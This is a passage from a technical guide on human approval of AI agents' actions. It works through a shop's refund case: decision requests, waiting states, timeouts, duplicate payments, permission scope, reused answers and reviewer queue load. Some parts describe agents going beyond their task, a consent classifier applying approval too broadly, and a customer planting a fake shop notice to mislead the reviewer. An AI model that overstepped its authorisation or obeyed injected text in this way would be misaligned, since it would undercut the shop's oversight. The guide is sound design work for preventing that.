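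The request can point to the original data instead of including a copy. Fondsites suggests record identifiers, redacted excerpts or links to a restricted location. With a link, the shop's usual access rules still apply, and no copy remains in an inbox if the shop deletes the data. But the manager needs permission to open the link, possibly on his phone, and the data may have changed since the agent read it. The request should therefore include the time the agent read it, and the shop should keep a record of the version the manager saw in case somebody later questions his decision.

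Protecting a customer's privacy can conflict with quoting her directly. If she writes that she is cancelling because her husband has died, a privacy filter might reduce this to "personal reasons", and the manager might then offer her an exchange. The shop can put her message in the decision queue, which the manager has to log in to read, and send only a notification to his phone, such as "Refund decision needed by 17:00, order 1182". If part of her message is both private and irrelevant to the decision, the agent can leave it out and mark where it did so.

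### Text written by outsiders

Quoting the customer also lets a dishonest customer put misleading text in front of the manager. A complaint could include a line, made to look like a notice from the shop, saying that the accounts team has already checked the refund. If the request doesn't show which words are the customer's, the manager may believe that line. He has more authority than the agent, so deceiving him can do more damage.

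Auto mode protects its classifier from hostile text in tool results by withholding those results. But if the user never named a particular job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the job's name in a search or made it up. The shop cannot withhold the customer's message, because her words are part of the evidence. It should mark them as hers and keep them separate from its own statements.

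In the complete request above, the customer wrote only the words in quotation marks. The software should always put the customer's text in the same labelled place and show it as plain text, without working links, buttons or formatting that could imitate the shop's screens. If the message is long, the software should visibly shorten it so nobody can push the deadline or the warning about missing evidence off the screen. The amount, the sender's login and the shipping status should come directly from the shop's records. Hossain and colleagues build their screen this way, from events recorded by software that never relies on the agent's account of what it did.

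The agent's text also needs its own label. In HEM, the software checks descriptions of the options for loaded wording and urgency. If it finds any in a description that the agent wrote, it substitutes its own description and logs both versions. This may stop crude attempts to pressure the manager, but it depends on a classifier that can miss subtler ones. The software also signs the whole request, which helps to show that nobody altered it on the way to him. A signed request can still contain a customer's false claim.

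An agent can also accidentally present an outsider's claim as something it has checked. Suppose the customer writes that a colleague of the manager's has already agreed to the refund, and the agent summarises this as "refund agreed with staff". To prevent this, the software can require each factual statement in the request to link to the record that supports it. If the only support is the customer's message, the request should read "the customer says that a member of staff agreed", and the manager can ask his colleague.

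## How the question waits and the answer returns to the same record

The agent sends its request at 14:10, but the manager may not open it for an hour or two. In the meantime, the customer may change her mind, the warehouse may load the desk, and somebody may restart the agent's server. The answer still has to reach the right order, and the shop has to act on it exactly once.

### Five states for one refund

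A state machine is a list of the conditions, or states, that something can be in and the events that move it between them. Five states are enough for the refund.

| State | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The agent is working on the request | The gate sends the refund to the manager |
| Pending | The question is waiting, and the agent may not change the order | An answer arrives or time runs out |
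| Answered | The manager has decided, but the shop has not finished acting on the decision | The software acts on it and tells the customer |
| Timed out | The manager's time has run out | A substitute receives the question, or a rule set in advance applies |
| Closed | The shop has acted and the customer knows the outcome | Nothing, unless somebody reopens the request |

The refund request for order 1182 becomes pending at 14:10. If the manager approves it at 15:30, it becomes answered. The software then cancels the order, pays the €640 and e-mails the customer, which closes the request. If the manager doesn't answer in time, the request times out, then becomes pending again when a substitute receives it.

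"Answered" and "closed" are separate statuses because the payment can fail after the manager approves it. If approval alone closed the request, nobody would be looking for a payment that was approved but never reached the customer. In HEM, the wait ends once the controller has processed the decision, so a shop that uses HEM needs its own status for the payment.

While a question is pending, Sato requires the controller to reject every change the agent attempts, even one that policy would permit. The agent may still plan and read the order. The draft is unclear about how far this freeze extends, since one section applies it to the agent's whole session and another treats each record separately. The shop should freeze only order 1182, so that the agent can still correct the address on the customer's €90 order.

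### What to save before notifying the manager

An agent that keeps running while it waits for an answer can lose the question. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that AgentCore, the company's service for hosting agents, ends a program's session after 15 minutes if waiting for a reviewer stops it from responding to health checks.

AWS recommends saving the full context of the decision in durable storage before notifying the reviewer. If the software notified the manager first and then crashed, he could approve a request that the shop no longer had. If the software saves the request first and then crashes, it can find the request after restarting, detect that no notification went out, and send one. At worst, he receives two notifications for the same request.

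For the refund, the software should save the request as the manager will see it, its identifier, the exact tool calls to run if it is approved, the results of the agent's completed steps, who may answer, and a way to reach the customer if she has left the conversation.

After a restart, ordinary software can carry out the saved action without asking the model to write the tool call again. If the model had to rewrite the call, it might produce a different amount.

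### Why an answer in a chat thread gets lost

An answer has to include the identifier of its question. On AWS, the approval application returns the workflow's task token with the manager's answer, so the manager only has to press a button.

Suppose he instead writes "fine, go ahead" in the staff chat while two refunds are waiting. His message doesn't identify which one he is approving. An agent that picked the more likely refund would be guessing, just as it would with "my order".

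Shahid and colleagues argue that organisations now keep such decisions, if at all, in application code, chat threads, ticket comments and people's memories. In one of their invented cases, an agency has a client's e-mail saying "looks great let's go". Six months later, a new marketing chief disputes the campaign, her predecessor has left, and nobody can establish what he approved. They propose a signed approval that includes a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file.

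The manager can still answer from the chat if the message has buttons that carry the identifier. If he types a reply, the software should respond with a link to the request, or he will think he has dealt with it.

### How existing systems pause and resume

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes two durable kinds of approval on the company's platform for running agents. A workflow can hold a task for months without keeping the agent running. In Code Mode, the model writes a short program that calls several tools, and the software pauses the program before any call that needs approval. After approval, the software reruns the program from the start, but takes the results of completed calls from a log instead of repeating them.

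LangGraph, an open-source framework for building agents, has a function called "interrupt" that saves the agent's state and waits. When the answer arrives, LangGraph runs the interrupted step again from its beginning. If that step sent the customer a message before the pause, she would receive it twice unless the developer prevented this.

Two widely used protocols also have ways to wait for input. Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different makers pass work to one another, marks a paused task as "input required". The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, lets a tool's server request input from the user during a call, a feature called "elicitation". Cloudflare expects these exchanges to take minutes. MCP's November 2025 version added an experimental "input required" state for longer tasks.

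| Mechanism | What links the answer to the question | What happens after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AWS task token | The token | The workflow continues from the paused step |
| Cloudflare workflow approval | The workflow's identifier | The workflow continues from the paused step |
| Cloudflare Code Mode | The execution's identifier | The program runs again, with completed calls taken from the log |
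| LangGraph interrupt | The thread's identifier | The interrupted step runs again |
| A2A "input required" | The task's identifier | The agent continues the same task |
| MCP elicitation | The server's request | The tool call continues |

A2A and MCP send the question back to the side the work came from. If the customer's AI assistant contacts the shop through A2A, the "input required" state is right for asking which order she means. That state would be misleading while the manager decides, because it would indicate to the assistant that the shop was waiting for the customer. The task should stay in A2A's "working" state, with a message that a person is reviewing the refund.

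CHAP focuses on recording the collaboration and leaves long waits to existing workflow software. Its software writes each change of state and the matching log entry in one operation, so neither can exist without the other. The log is append-only, so corrections are added as new entries and earlier ones stay unchanged. Anyone who doubts an order's status can rebuild it from the log. In Shahid and colleagues' support case, an agent proposes a credit above a threshold, and they replay the case in fifteen log entries.

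Cloudflare's sample code first writes the approval to an audit table and then releases the workflow. If the second step failed, the table would list an approved expense while the workflow was still waiting. An append-only log can also conflict with a customer's right to have her data deleted. Shahid and colleagues have not solved this problem, but advise keeping sensitive content outside the log.

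### HEM's six answers

Software that resumes the agent also has to know what each answer allows. Sato defines six.

| Answer | Effect | Use in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The action goes ahead if policy permits it | Refund €640 |
| Approve with constraints | The action goes ahead within added limits, which may expire | Refund the desk but not the express delivery |
| Redirect | The agent takes a different action instead | Offer an exchange |
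| Terminate | The agent's session ends and it loses its authorisation | Stop an agent that is misbehaving |
| Defer | The reviewer gets more time | Call the bank about a disputed payment |
| Approve with payment | The agent gets a larger budget for its own work | None for this refund |

The last answer applies only when an agent is running out of a resource such as tokens, and is unrelated to paying customers. The controller must verify the purchase before adding to the agent's budget.

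The list does not include a plain "no". HEM offers a denial only when the controller asks for clarification or confirmation before an action, and Sato has not decided whether denial should be a separate answer. To decline the €640 refund, the manager would have to redirect the agent to another action, such as releasing the order for shipping, or end its session. The shop could let him decline directly by configuring the refund as a permitted action that needs confirmation.

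If a constraint expires before the action starts, the controller checks the action without it. Suppose the manager approves up to €600 until 17:00. The shop should make his approval expire along with the cap, or a payment at 17:05 could go out without any cap.

### Why an approval does not override a policy denial

After the manager approves, the controller checks the refund against policy again. If policy denies it, the denial stands. Sato has a person judge whether the action is appropriate in the circumstances and uses policy to determine whether it is permitted.

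This can protect the shop when the manager lacks information. Suppose the customer's bank has already taken back the €640 after a dispute, and a shop rule forbids refunds on disputed payments. If the manager approves the refund without knowing about the dispute, the rule still blocks it, so the shop does not lose the money twice.

Under HEM, the manager has to change a rule before he can make an exception to it, even if he wrote the rule himself. That takes longer, but it prevents him from breaking a rule by accident when he approves something in a hurry.

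Sato does not explain how the second check detects that a person has approved. If applied literally, the rule that sent the refund to the manager could send it to him again. When he approves with constraints, the controller adds them to the information used in the policy check. The controller could record a plain approval in the same way.

### Signatures and reasons

The manager signs his answer digitally, with a key that the controller can match to him. His signature covers the identifier of the request, his own identity, the type of answer and the time, but not the order or the amount. Anyone who later wants to prove that he approved €640 for order 1182 must therefore also check the controller's signature on the original request.

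If the manager approves with a cap of €600, neither signature covers the cap, so someone who intercepted the answer on its way to the controller could raise the cap. An implementation should include such details in what the manager signs.

HEM keeps the reviewer's reasons in a separate rationale record, which nobody can edit once it is saved. The record contains a category and an explanation, plus the safety reason if the reviewer terminated the session. It is required when a reviewer terminates a session or approves certain high-stakes actions, such as medical ones, recommended when a reviewer adds constraints, and optional for an ordinary approval. The software checks that the required fields are present but not whether the reasons are good, so it would accept "ok" as an explanation.

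### When nobody answers

In HEM, each reviewer has a time limit of at least 60 seconds, which starts when the controller sends the request. If the limit passes, the controller normally notifies the next person on the list within 30 seconds. If a notification fails, the controller moves on without waiting. The substitute needs enough authority for the decision, so a warehouse supervisor who always answers quickly can't substitute if he isn't authorized to approve €640.

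The reminders can cut this time short. By default, the controller sends one after five minutes without activity, and it may send at most three. If the reviewer ignores the third, his turn ends even if he has time left. At that rate, a manager who had 90 minutes could lose his turn after about 15 minutes in a meeting. An organization that uses HEM should lengthen the interval.

A reviewer can defer once per request, for no longer than the original time limit. If the manager has 90 minutes from 14:10 and defers for another 90, his new deadline is 17:10, ten minutes after the warehouse closes tonight's shipment. The software should warn him of this when he defers.

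If nobody on the list answers, HEM either suspends the record or ends the agent's session, whichever the shop chose in advance. It lets silence count as approval in a few cases, but never when policy sent the request to a person or when the shop has classed the action as high-value, so the €640 refund cannot go through without an answer.

Developers can still let an action go ahead without approval by accident. In Cloudflare's basic example, a workflow waits up to seven days for approval of an expense, then processes the expense without checking that an approval arrived. A later example treats an empty result as a timeout and stops. If a timeout returns an empty result, a workflow copied from only the basic example would pay every expense that nobody looked at.

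CHAP's short questions carry a default answer for when nobody replies. In one of Shahid and colleagues' examples, a company's question-answering bot asks HR whether parental leave covers adoption in the same way as birth. If nobody replies by the deadline, the answer is "needs-case-by-case". This default is safe to use without a reply because it promises the employee nothing and leaves the decision with a person.

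If nobody answers, the agent should take that as a no whenever it has asked to do something it is not otherwise allowed to do, especially something the shop could not undo. AWS likewise suggests a safe fallback, typically blocking the operation. The agent should block the refund without declining it, because if the refund were declined, the desk would ship tonight to a customer who had asked in time to cancel the order. Holding the order is safer, since it delays the desk by a day at most if the manager declines the next morning. The hold cannot go on indefinitely, but the shop's terms promise a full refund before dispatch, so the customer's request should stay open until somebody with authority has answered it.

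### If the desk ships while the manager decides

Suppose the hold reaches the warehouse too late, when the desk is already on a lorry that leaves at 15:00. At 16:20 the manager reads that the order had not shipped as of 14:05 and approves the payment. If the software pays exactly what he approved, the customer gets the €640 and also receives the desk a day later.

HEM's freeze does not prevent this, because it stops only changes that go through the controller. The second policy check will catch the problem if a rule allows refunds only before dispatch and the software gives the check the order's current status instead of the saved one.

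More generally, the software should check the important facts again just before it acts. For this refund, it should confirm that the order has not shipped, that nobody has already refunded it, and that the customer has not withdrawn her request. If any of these facts has changed, the software should not pay. The manager agreed to refund a desk that was still in the warehouse, so if the desk has since shipped, he should get a new request that begins with that change. A new phone number on the customer's account would not justify asking him again.

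A check can be out of date within seconds, so the software should cancel the order first, wait for the warehouse system to confirm, and only then pay. If the lorry has left, the cancellation fails and the software does not pay.

Under HEM, if someone suspends or abandons the larger task during the wait, the controller ends the agent's session, withdraws the request and informs anyone it has already notified. The shop should do something milder when a customer writes at 15:00 that she will keep the desk after all. It should withdraw the request and release the hold without ending the conversation.

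### How to avoid paying twice

HEM might receive the same answer twice if the manager presses "approve" again or his browser resends the answer after a lost connection. HEM rejects any answer to a request that is no longer pending and logs the attempt. Sato had earlier said the signature blocked repeated answers, but corrected the claim because an exact copy of a signed answer also has a valid signature.

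This does not protect the payment itself. Suppose the software requests the €640 payment and the connection drops before the payment service confirms it. The software then has no record of whether the money went out. A second attempt may pay the customer twice, but without one she may get nothing.

Many payment services solve this with an idempotency key, a unique reference that the shop sends with the payment. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the first result instead of making a second payment. The shop should create the key once and save it with the decision request, so that every retry uses the same one, even after a restart. A log like Code Mode's is not enough, because the server could fail after the payment but before it writes the log entry. Services may discard old keys, so the shop should check whether the payment went through before making a late retry.

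HEM creates a further risk because Sato is unclear about who carries out an approved action. One section has the controller execute it, and another allows the agent to "re-execute" its original action after approval. An implementation that did both could send two payments with different keys. The shop should have a single component execute approved actions.

### What the customer is told

HEM specifies what reviewers receive but has no equivalent message for a customer who is waiting. The support case that Shahid and colleagues replay ends with a notice to the reviewer that the final response has gone out. The shop has to write its own messages, and the first could be:

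> A refund of €640 needs a manager's approval, and I have sent him your request. We are holding the desk and have not refunded anything yet. We will e-mail you by 17:30 today, even if he has not decided.

This message does not predict his answer, because the customer might rely on the prediction. It promises an e-mail by 17:30, not a decision, because the shop can be sure of keeping that promise. The agent should mention the hold only after the warehouse system confirms it.

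The customer should also be able to check the status herself. AWS describes agents that acknowledge a long task immediately and let the user check back later. In the shop, the order page could show "refund awaiting approval". If she asks the agent again, it should find the pending request and report its status rather than send the manager a second request.

If nobody has decided by 17:30, the e-mail should tell her who has the request now, such as "another manager", and when she will next hear from the shop. Once the payment service confirms the refund, she should learn the amount, which card it went to and when to expect it. If the manager declines, she needs to know why and what she can do next, such as returning the desk after delivery. The software should not automatically send her his written reason, since it may mention that he suspects fraud. If the final e-mail bounces, the request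 stays "answered" so that staff can see that she still has to be told.

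## How far one answer reaches

The manager approved the €640 refund for order 1182. A week later, another customer wants to cancel an order for a €600 wardrobe, and the agent finds the manager's earlier approval in the shop's records. The agent could treat it as a decision that settles only the first case, a precedent that suggests how similar cases should go, or a rule that settles future cases in advance.

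### How a yes turns into a higher limit

| Reading of "yes, refund the €640" | What the agent does about the wardrobe |
|---|---|
| Decision | Asks the manager |
| Precedent | Asks the manager and mentions the desk, or pays because the cases look alike |
| Rule | Pays, because €600 is less than the €640 he allowed |

The manager made his decision about one desk, still in the warehouse, that a logged-in customer had paid for in full. If the agent treats his answer as a rule, the shop's limit rises from €200 to €640 although nobody chose to raise it. The agent might then pay for a wardrobe that has already shipped, because it kept only the amount from his answer.

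The earlier answer is good evidence of what he would say now, but it doesn't replace his approval. The agent can mention the desk in its new request so he can decide faster.

An agent can also apply a refusal too broadly. Suppose the manager declines one large refund because he suspects fraud. If the agent concludes that he doesn't approve large refunds, it will turn away honest customers without asking him. The shop is less likely to notice this mistake than a wrong payment, because no money moves.

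Some reviewers can decide individual cases but not set rules. A deputy who can approve single refunds while the manager is away may have no authority to change the agent's limit, so the agent should not treat her approval as a new limit, even if she meant it as one.

### Real consent for a different action

Auto mode's classifier makes a similar error. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it applied real consent to an action that the consent did not cover, as it did with "clean up the PR". It can also mistake a user's approval of one action for approval of a similar one.

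The classifier stops when it finds something that looks like approval, without checking how much damage the user agreed to risk. A user who lets the agent delete one temporary folder has not agreed to let it delete a shared one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The finding is probably based on only about nine misses.

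A clear statement of what the user has authorised helps the agent itself stay within its task. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks with and without such a statement. Claude Code never exceeded the task with the statement, but did so in 17.1% of cases without it. The researchers see this as a problem for tests that spell out the limits, because an agent can match the wording instead of working out the limits itself. A shop can use this behaviour, provided the permission mentions everything that matters.

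### What a permission should state

A permission should state the action, the object, the amount, the requester and the expiry. The software can copy these from the decision request, so the manager still only has to press a button.

| Part | For the desk | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Cancel the order and refund the original card | The agent sends the money to another account |
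| Object | Order 1182 | The agent also refunds the customer's other order |
| Amount | €640, once | The agent pays more, or pays again |
| Requester | The customer logged in to the account that placed the order | Somebody else uses the approval |
| Expiry | 17:00 today | The agent pays next month, after the desk has arrived |

The approval should also apply only to the proposal the manager saw. Suppose the payment fails and the agent tries again, but for €665 because it has added a goodwill payment. If the software attached his approval to the refund of order 1182, the larger payment could go through. *Janus* (2026), which describes a system for keeping verifiable records of agents' actions, reports a case of this failure. The system's audit had found every decision correct because it checked each one in isolation.

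*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems keep their boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan. If the customer's card has expired and the agent wants to pay by bank transfer instead, the manager should get a new request. The order and the amount are the same, but the money would go to an account he has not approved.

A standing permission, which also covers future cases, needs the same five parts with wider values. For example, the manager might let the agent refund up to €300 on any unshipped order, to the card used to pay for it, at the account holder's request, until 31 January.

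He must also be able to withdraw the permission. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when agents delegate work to one another, a withdrawal may not reach all of them, and one may continue as if it still had consent. The shop's agents should therefore look up the permission each time they use it instead of keeping a copy.

### Broad permissions in Claude Code

In Claude Code, a user can turn one approval into a rule. When the agent wants to run `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the user can approve it once or choose "don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule also covers versions of the command the user hasn't seen. Claude Code saves the rule for later sessions in the same project, whereas permission to edit files ends with the session. According to Anthropic, a prompt offers the lasting option only if it can show everything the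 option would allow. The shop could apply the same condition before giving the manager a "don't ask again" button.

Users can also write their own rules, and many write very broad ones. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. It says 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run any code, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. If they are percentages of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. Otherwise, about half of them did, or roughly a quarter of active users.

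Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure combines very different choices, since a user who stops the prompts for `npm test` lets the agent do far less without asking than a user who stops them all.

AWS accepts lasting permissions for routine operations, but wants each one limited to a specific command, form of input or resource. It says nobody should issue "wildcard" grants, which approve every future operation of a type whatever its details, because they effectively remove human oversight from those operations. It says riskier operations should either be ineligible for lasting permission or need fresh confirmation at set intervals.

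Many Claude Code users have thus granted broad rules that AWS says nobody should grant. They may have done so because a narrow rule stops matching when the agent words a command differently, and the user is prompted again. The broad rules that auto mode suspends apply again when the user switches to another mode.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, software that lets users choose how much one answer permits. In the paper's example, a user lets an agent search files for prices and clicks "always allow". The agent can then search the user's whole home folder with the same tool. ConLeash instead offers permission for the current file or for the sales folder, and asks again if the agent goes outside the chosen area. In 50 real sessions, it detected 278 of the 291 times an agent went outside that area.

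Participants in a 16-person study granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones in the ordinary interface. Narrower options may therefore lead people to grant lasting permissions more often, although each one allows less.

People who don't write software may be reluctant to commit to a rule that always allows or always forbids an action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 35 of them choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for an assistant's spending, messages, deletions and access to private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules.

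The rules cut prompts in a simulated day from 18 to an average of 10.9. Five of the 18 actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically, so participants' own choices removed only about two prompts per person. Participants who set rules also blocked fewer unrequested actions than people who set none and approved every action separately. Most of the unrequested actions went ahead because a participant approved them when asked, not because of an "allow" rule.

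The categories may have been too broad to settle in advance. A rule about spending covered both an airport ride the user had requested and a $25 lounge pass they hadn't. But this can't be the whole explanation, because 23 of the 35 also chose "ask" for private data, where "never" would have blocked nothing they needed.

### Reusing answers automatically

Software can also reuse past answers without anyone writing a rule. *Agent memory*, documentation from the business-automation software company UiPath, describes a preview feature that stores each escalation with the person's answer. Before escalating again, the agent searches for a similar past case. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the agent applies the old outcome without asking anyone.

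If the manager has approved ten refunds on unshipped orders, asking him about an eleventh may waste his time and keep a customer waiting. Reusing his earlier answers can also make the shop more consistent, since he might answer the same question differently on a busy day.

A person's past decisions help predict their later ones. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, trained a model to predict whether people would let an agent use their data. It was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 66.9% without the person's earlier decisions. When it was confident, it was right 94.4% of the time.

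If reused answers were as accurate for refunds as the confident predictions, about six in every 100 would be wrong. At the €4 per question assumed earlier, 100 reused answers would save about €400 of the manager's time, which is less than the €640 lost in one wrongful payment.

Two cases can also look alike but differ in the fact that matters. The wardrobe request may match the desk request in wording, price and customer history, but only the wardrobe has shipped. UiPath's *Configuring agent memory* describes how an administrator can choose which inputs count towards similarity, set how much weight each carries, and test which past answers the agent would reuse. But close matches on the other inputs could still outweigh the difference in shipping status. The shop should require an exact match on facts that can change the answer, and use similarity only to find cases worth comparing.

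UiPath's feature also uses only the closest match. If the manager approved the most similar past refund but declined another that was almost as similar, the agent applies the approval and ignores the refusal. ConLeash is safer because it asks the user when the most specific rules that apply conflict.

When an agent reuses a person's answer, it can repeat a mistake many times. Suppose the manager is in a hurry and approves a refund by mistake. He would have noticed the error on the next similar request, but the agent answers that request from memory, so he never sees it. Several agents can share one memory, so the mistake can also spread to conversations in which the original agent took no part.

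An earlier version of the feature limited this risk. Stored answers expired after three months, and the person answering could choose not to store an answer, according to UiPath's *Escalations and Agent Memory* (September 2025). Neither safeguard appears in the current documentation, although administrators can disable or delete stored answers.

Finally, reusing an answer can create a rule that nobody decided to make. In CHAP's example, a bot asks HR about parental leave, and an HR employee takes thirty seconds to answer that adoption counts the same as birth. The bot then stores this answer and quotes it to later employees as policy. The sample code stores only real answers, not the default that applies when nobody replies. Even so, the employee may have had authority to answer one colleague but not to set the company's leave policy. The bot should have separately asked whoever is responsible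 for the policy whether the answer applied to everyone.

### Changing the rule on purpose

CHAP also lets people study past answers before deciding whether to change a policy. When a reviewer overrides an agent's proposal, CHAP records the change, the reason and whether the reviewer kept the agent's underlying decision. If the shop's manager keeps approving refunds but rewrites the messages to customers, the agent is making good decisions but writing poor messages. If he keeps offering exchanges instead of refunds, the agent may be misjudging the cases, or the refund policy may be unclear.

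The abstention rate is another signal, and it can be a warning when it is low as well as when it is high. In Shahid and colleagues' sample check for giving an agent more freedom, the rate has to fall within an expected range. The shop's agent could abstain less often because it has better records, or because it has started to guess which order customers mean. The manager would have to look at complaints and corrected refunds to find out which.

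Shahid and colleagues caution against assuming that overrides are correct, because reviewers can be inconsistent, biased or rushed. The same caution applies to approvals. Suppose the manager approved all 30 refunds between €200 and €300 on unshipped orders last quarter. Software could draft a rule for such refunds, show him the 30 cases and let him accept, narrow or reject the rule. Yan similarly suggests that, after repeated approvals, a system could ask the user to confirm a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient.

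Even if the manager has approved thirty such refunds in a row, he might still decline nearly one in ten (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The rule should therefore expire after, say, three months, and the agent should send him a random sample of the refunds made under it. If he would have declined several of them, he can withdraw or narrow the rule before it expires. The agent still has to ask him about the €600 wardrobe, which is above the new limit.

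## How many questions people can answer

The request about the €600 wardrobe joins the manager's queue, and he can answer only a limited number of requests an hour. When a company adds agents, more questions come in, usually with no more people to answer them.

### Load

Load is the arrival rate of requests multiplied by the handling time. It is the number of people who would have to work without a pause to answer every request.

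Suppose a company runs 50 agents that each make 20 tool calls an hour. Its gate sends 10% of the calls to a person, who needs two minutes for each.

50 × 20 × 10% = 100 requests an hour

100 × 2 minutes = 200 minutes of work an hour, or 3.3 people

Three people working full time would fall 20 minutes of work further behind every hour, although each agent asks only twice an hour.

Cutting the number of questions may reduce the workload less than expected, because the easy ones are usually the first to go. According to an opinion article on the website of the consultancy Thoughtworks, once a chatbot takes over routine customer support enquiries, staff receive mostly difficult ones, which take longer. The article offers no data, but simple arithmetic illustrates the effect. If half of the manager's 20 hourly requests take one minute each and half take three, he has 40 minutes of work. If the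 agent learns to settle all the easy ones, the number of requests falls by half, but the work falls only to 30 minutes.

### Why delay grows faster than load

A manager who can answer 30 requests an hour can still fall behind when he receives an average of 29, because requests arrive unevenly. He can't save free time from a quiet spell for the next burst, and the closer he is to his limit, the fewer quiet spells he has for catching up.

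The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer. If λ requests arrive per hour and the reviewer can answer μ per hour, the mean time from request to answer is 1/(μ − λ) hours. The table uses μ = 30.

| Requests an hour | Share of his time in use | Mean time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes |

When requests increase by about a fifth, from 24 to 29 an hour, the delay becomes six times as long. At 30 or more an hour, the queue keeps growing for as long as requests arrive at that rate, so the delay has no stable average.

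The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of one another, and that handling times vary at random around a mean of two minutes, with many short ones and a few long ones. It also assumes that the reviewer is always available and takes requests in order, that nobody withdraws a request, and that the rates stay the same long enough for the averages to settle. If every request took exactly two minutes, the mean time to a decision at 29 requests an hour would be 31 minutes instead of 60. A manager who also has meetings would take longer than the table shows.

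Each question also delays the others. When the number of questions rises from 24 to 25 an hour, the average time to an answer rises from 10 minutes to 12. The agent that asks the extra question waits 12 minutes, and the other 24 questions each take two minutes longer, which adds 48 minutes. An agent that considers only its own wait will therefore ask too often.

### What waiting adds to the cost of asking

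When the agent was 70% sure which order the customer meant, asking the manager cost €6, guessing cost €12 and refusing cost €15, not counting the wait for an answer. If a crowded queue makes that wait cost €10, asking costs €16 and guessing becomes the cheapest option.

This result is defensible for the €90 order, which the agent may cancel without approval. The shop accepts a few more wrong cancellations on busy days in exchange for faster service.

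A long queue would not justify the agent making the €640 refund without asking the manager, because the queue's length has no bearing on whether the refund is right or whether he would agree to it. The limit has to hold however long the queue is. Otherwise, the agent would stop asking him when he was busiest, and a dishonest customer could get a large refund without scrutiny by first filling the queue with requests.

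If the agent may not guess, asking costs €16 and refusing costs €15, so a busy afternoon would lead it back to the dead-end refusal, turning customers away without telling the manager. It is better for the shop to hold the order and tell the customer when she will hear back, which removes most of the €10 cost of waiting.

### The San Francisco power cut

Some agents cannot wait without doing harm. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and it then waits for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created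 a backlog.

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that traffic signals began to fail at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 PM, requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM.

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 of Waymo's cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers' mistakes, not just stops at dark signals. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, confuses stops with cars when it reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. It also reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters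 on their way to two fires.

City staff could have told Waymo which cars to move first, but they could not get through on its phone line for emergency services, which had its own queue. They called 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site.

Outsiders can only roughly estimate the load on remote assistants for self-driving vehicles. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that seven companies with such vehicles, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo writes that an exchange typically lasts only seconds.

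If each of the 7,000 crossings had produced one request that took a full minute, 70 assistants could have answered them all in 100 minutes. So the day's total was probably manageable, and the trouble came from too many requests arriving at once. This estimate may be too low, because cars could have sent several requests at one junction and the same assistants also serve other cities.

The queue formula does not cover such a surge, because one power cut caused many cars to send the same question at once. A shop can have the same problem if its website shows a wrong price. The manager might receive 60 refund requests in an hour when he can answer only 30. Even if new requests then fall to 24 an hour, the backlog of 30 shrinks by only six an hour and takes five hours to clear.

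Letting cars go ahead when nobody answers, to avoid cases like the ambulance, would have meant skipping a safety check because the assistants were busy, on a night when junctions were unusually dangerous. The cars lacked a harmless way to wait. Several companies told the senator's office that their vehicles are often designed to reach a safe state, typically at the side of the road, if they cannot communicate with an assistant in time. A car needs the same fallback when its connection works but nobody answers its question.

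Waymo can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and lets them cross dark junctions with fewer requests. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. The company decided in advance to give the cars this extra freedom in a situation it had defined, and they do not gain it because the queue of requests is long.

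### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers use "fan-out" for the number of robots that one operator can handle. The load formula gives an upper limit on fan-out. In the company with 50 agents, each agent takes up four minutes of a person's time per hour, so one person could supervise at most 15 agents. With 12, the person would be busy 80% of the time, and agents would wait 10 minutes on average for an answer.

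Waymo's figures come to about 43 cars for each assistant on duty. This is the staffing ratio on ordinary days, not the number of cars an assistant could serve if more needed help at once. For banks, Banking Dive reports a McKinsey forecast that one employee will supervise 20 to 30 agents. If that employee had 25 agents and spent 80% of the day on questions that took two minutes each, each agent could send about one question an hour, half as many as in the example. The forecast therefore holds only if agents seldom need help or people can help them quickly.

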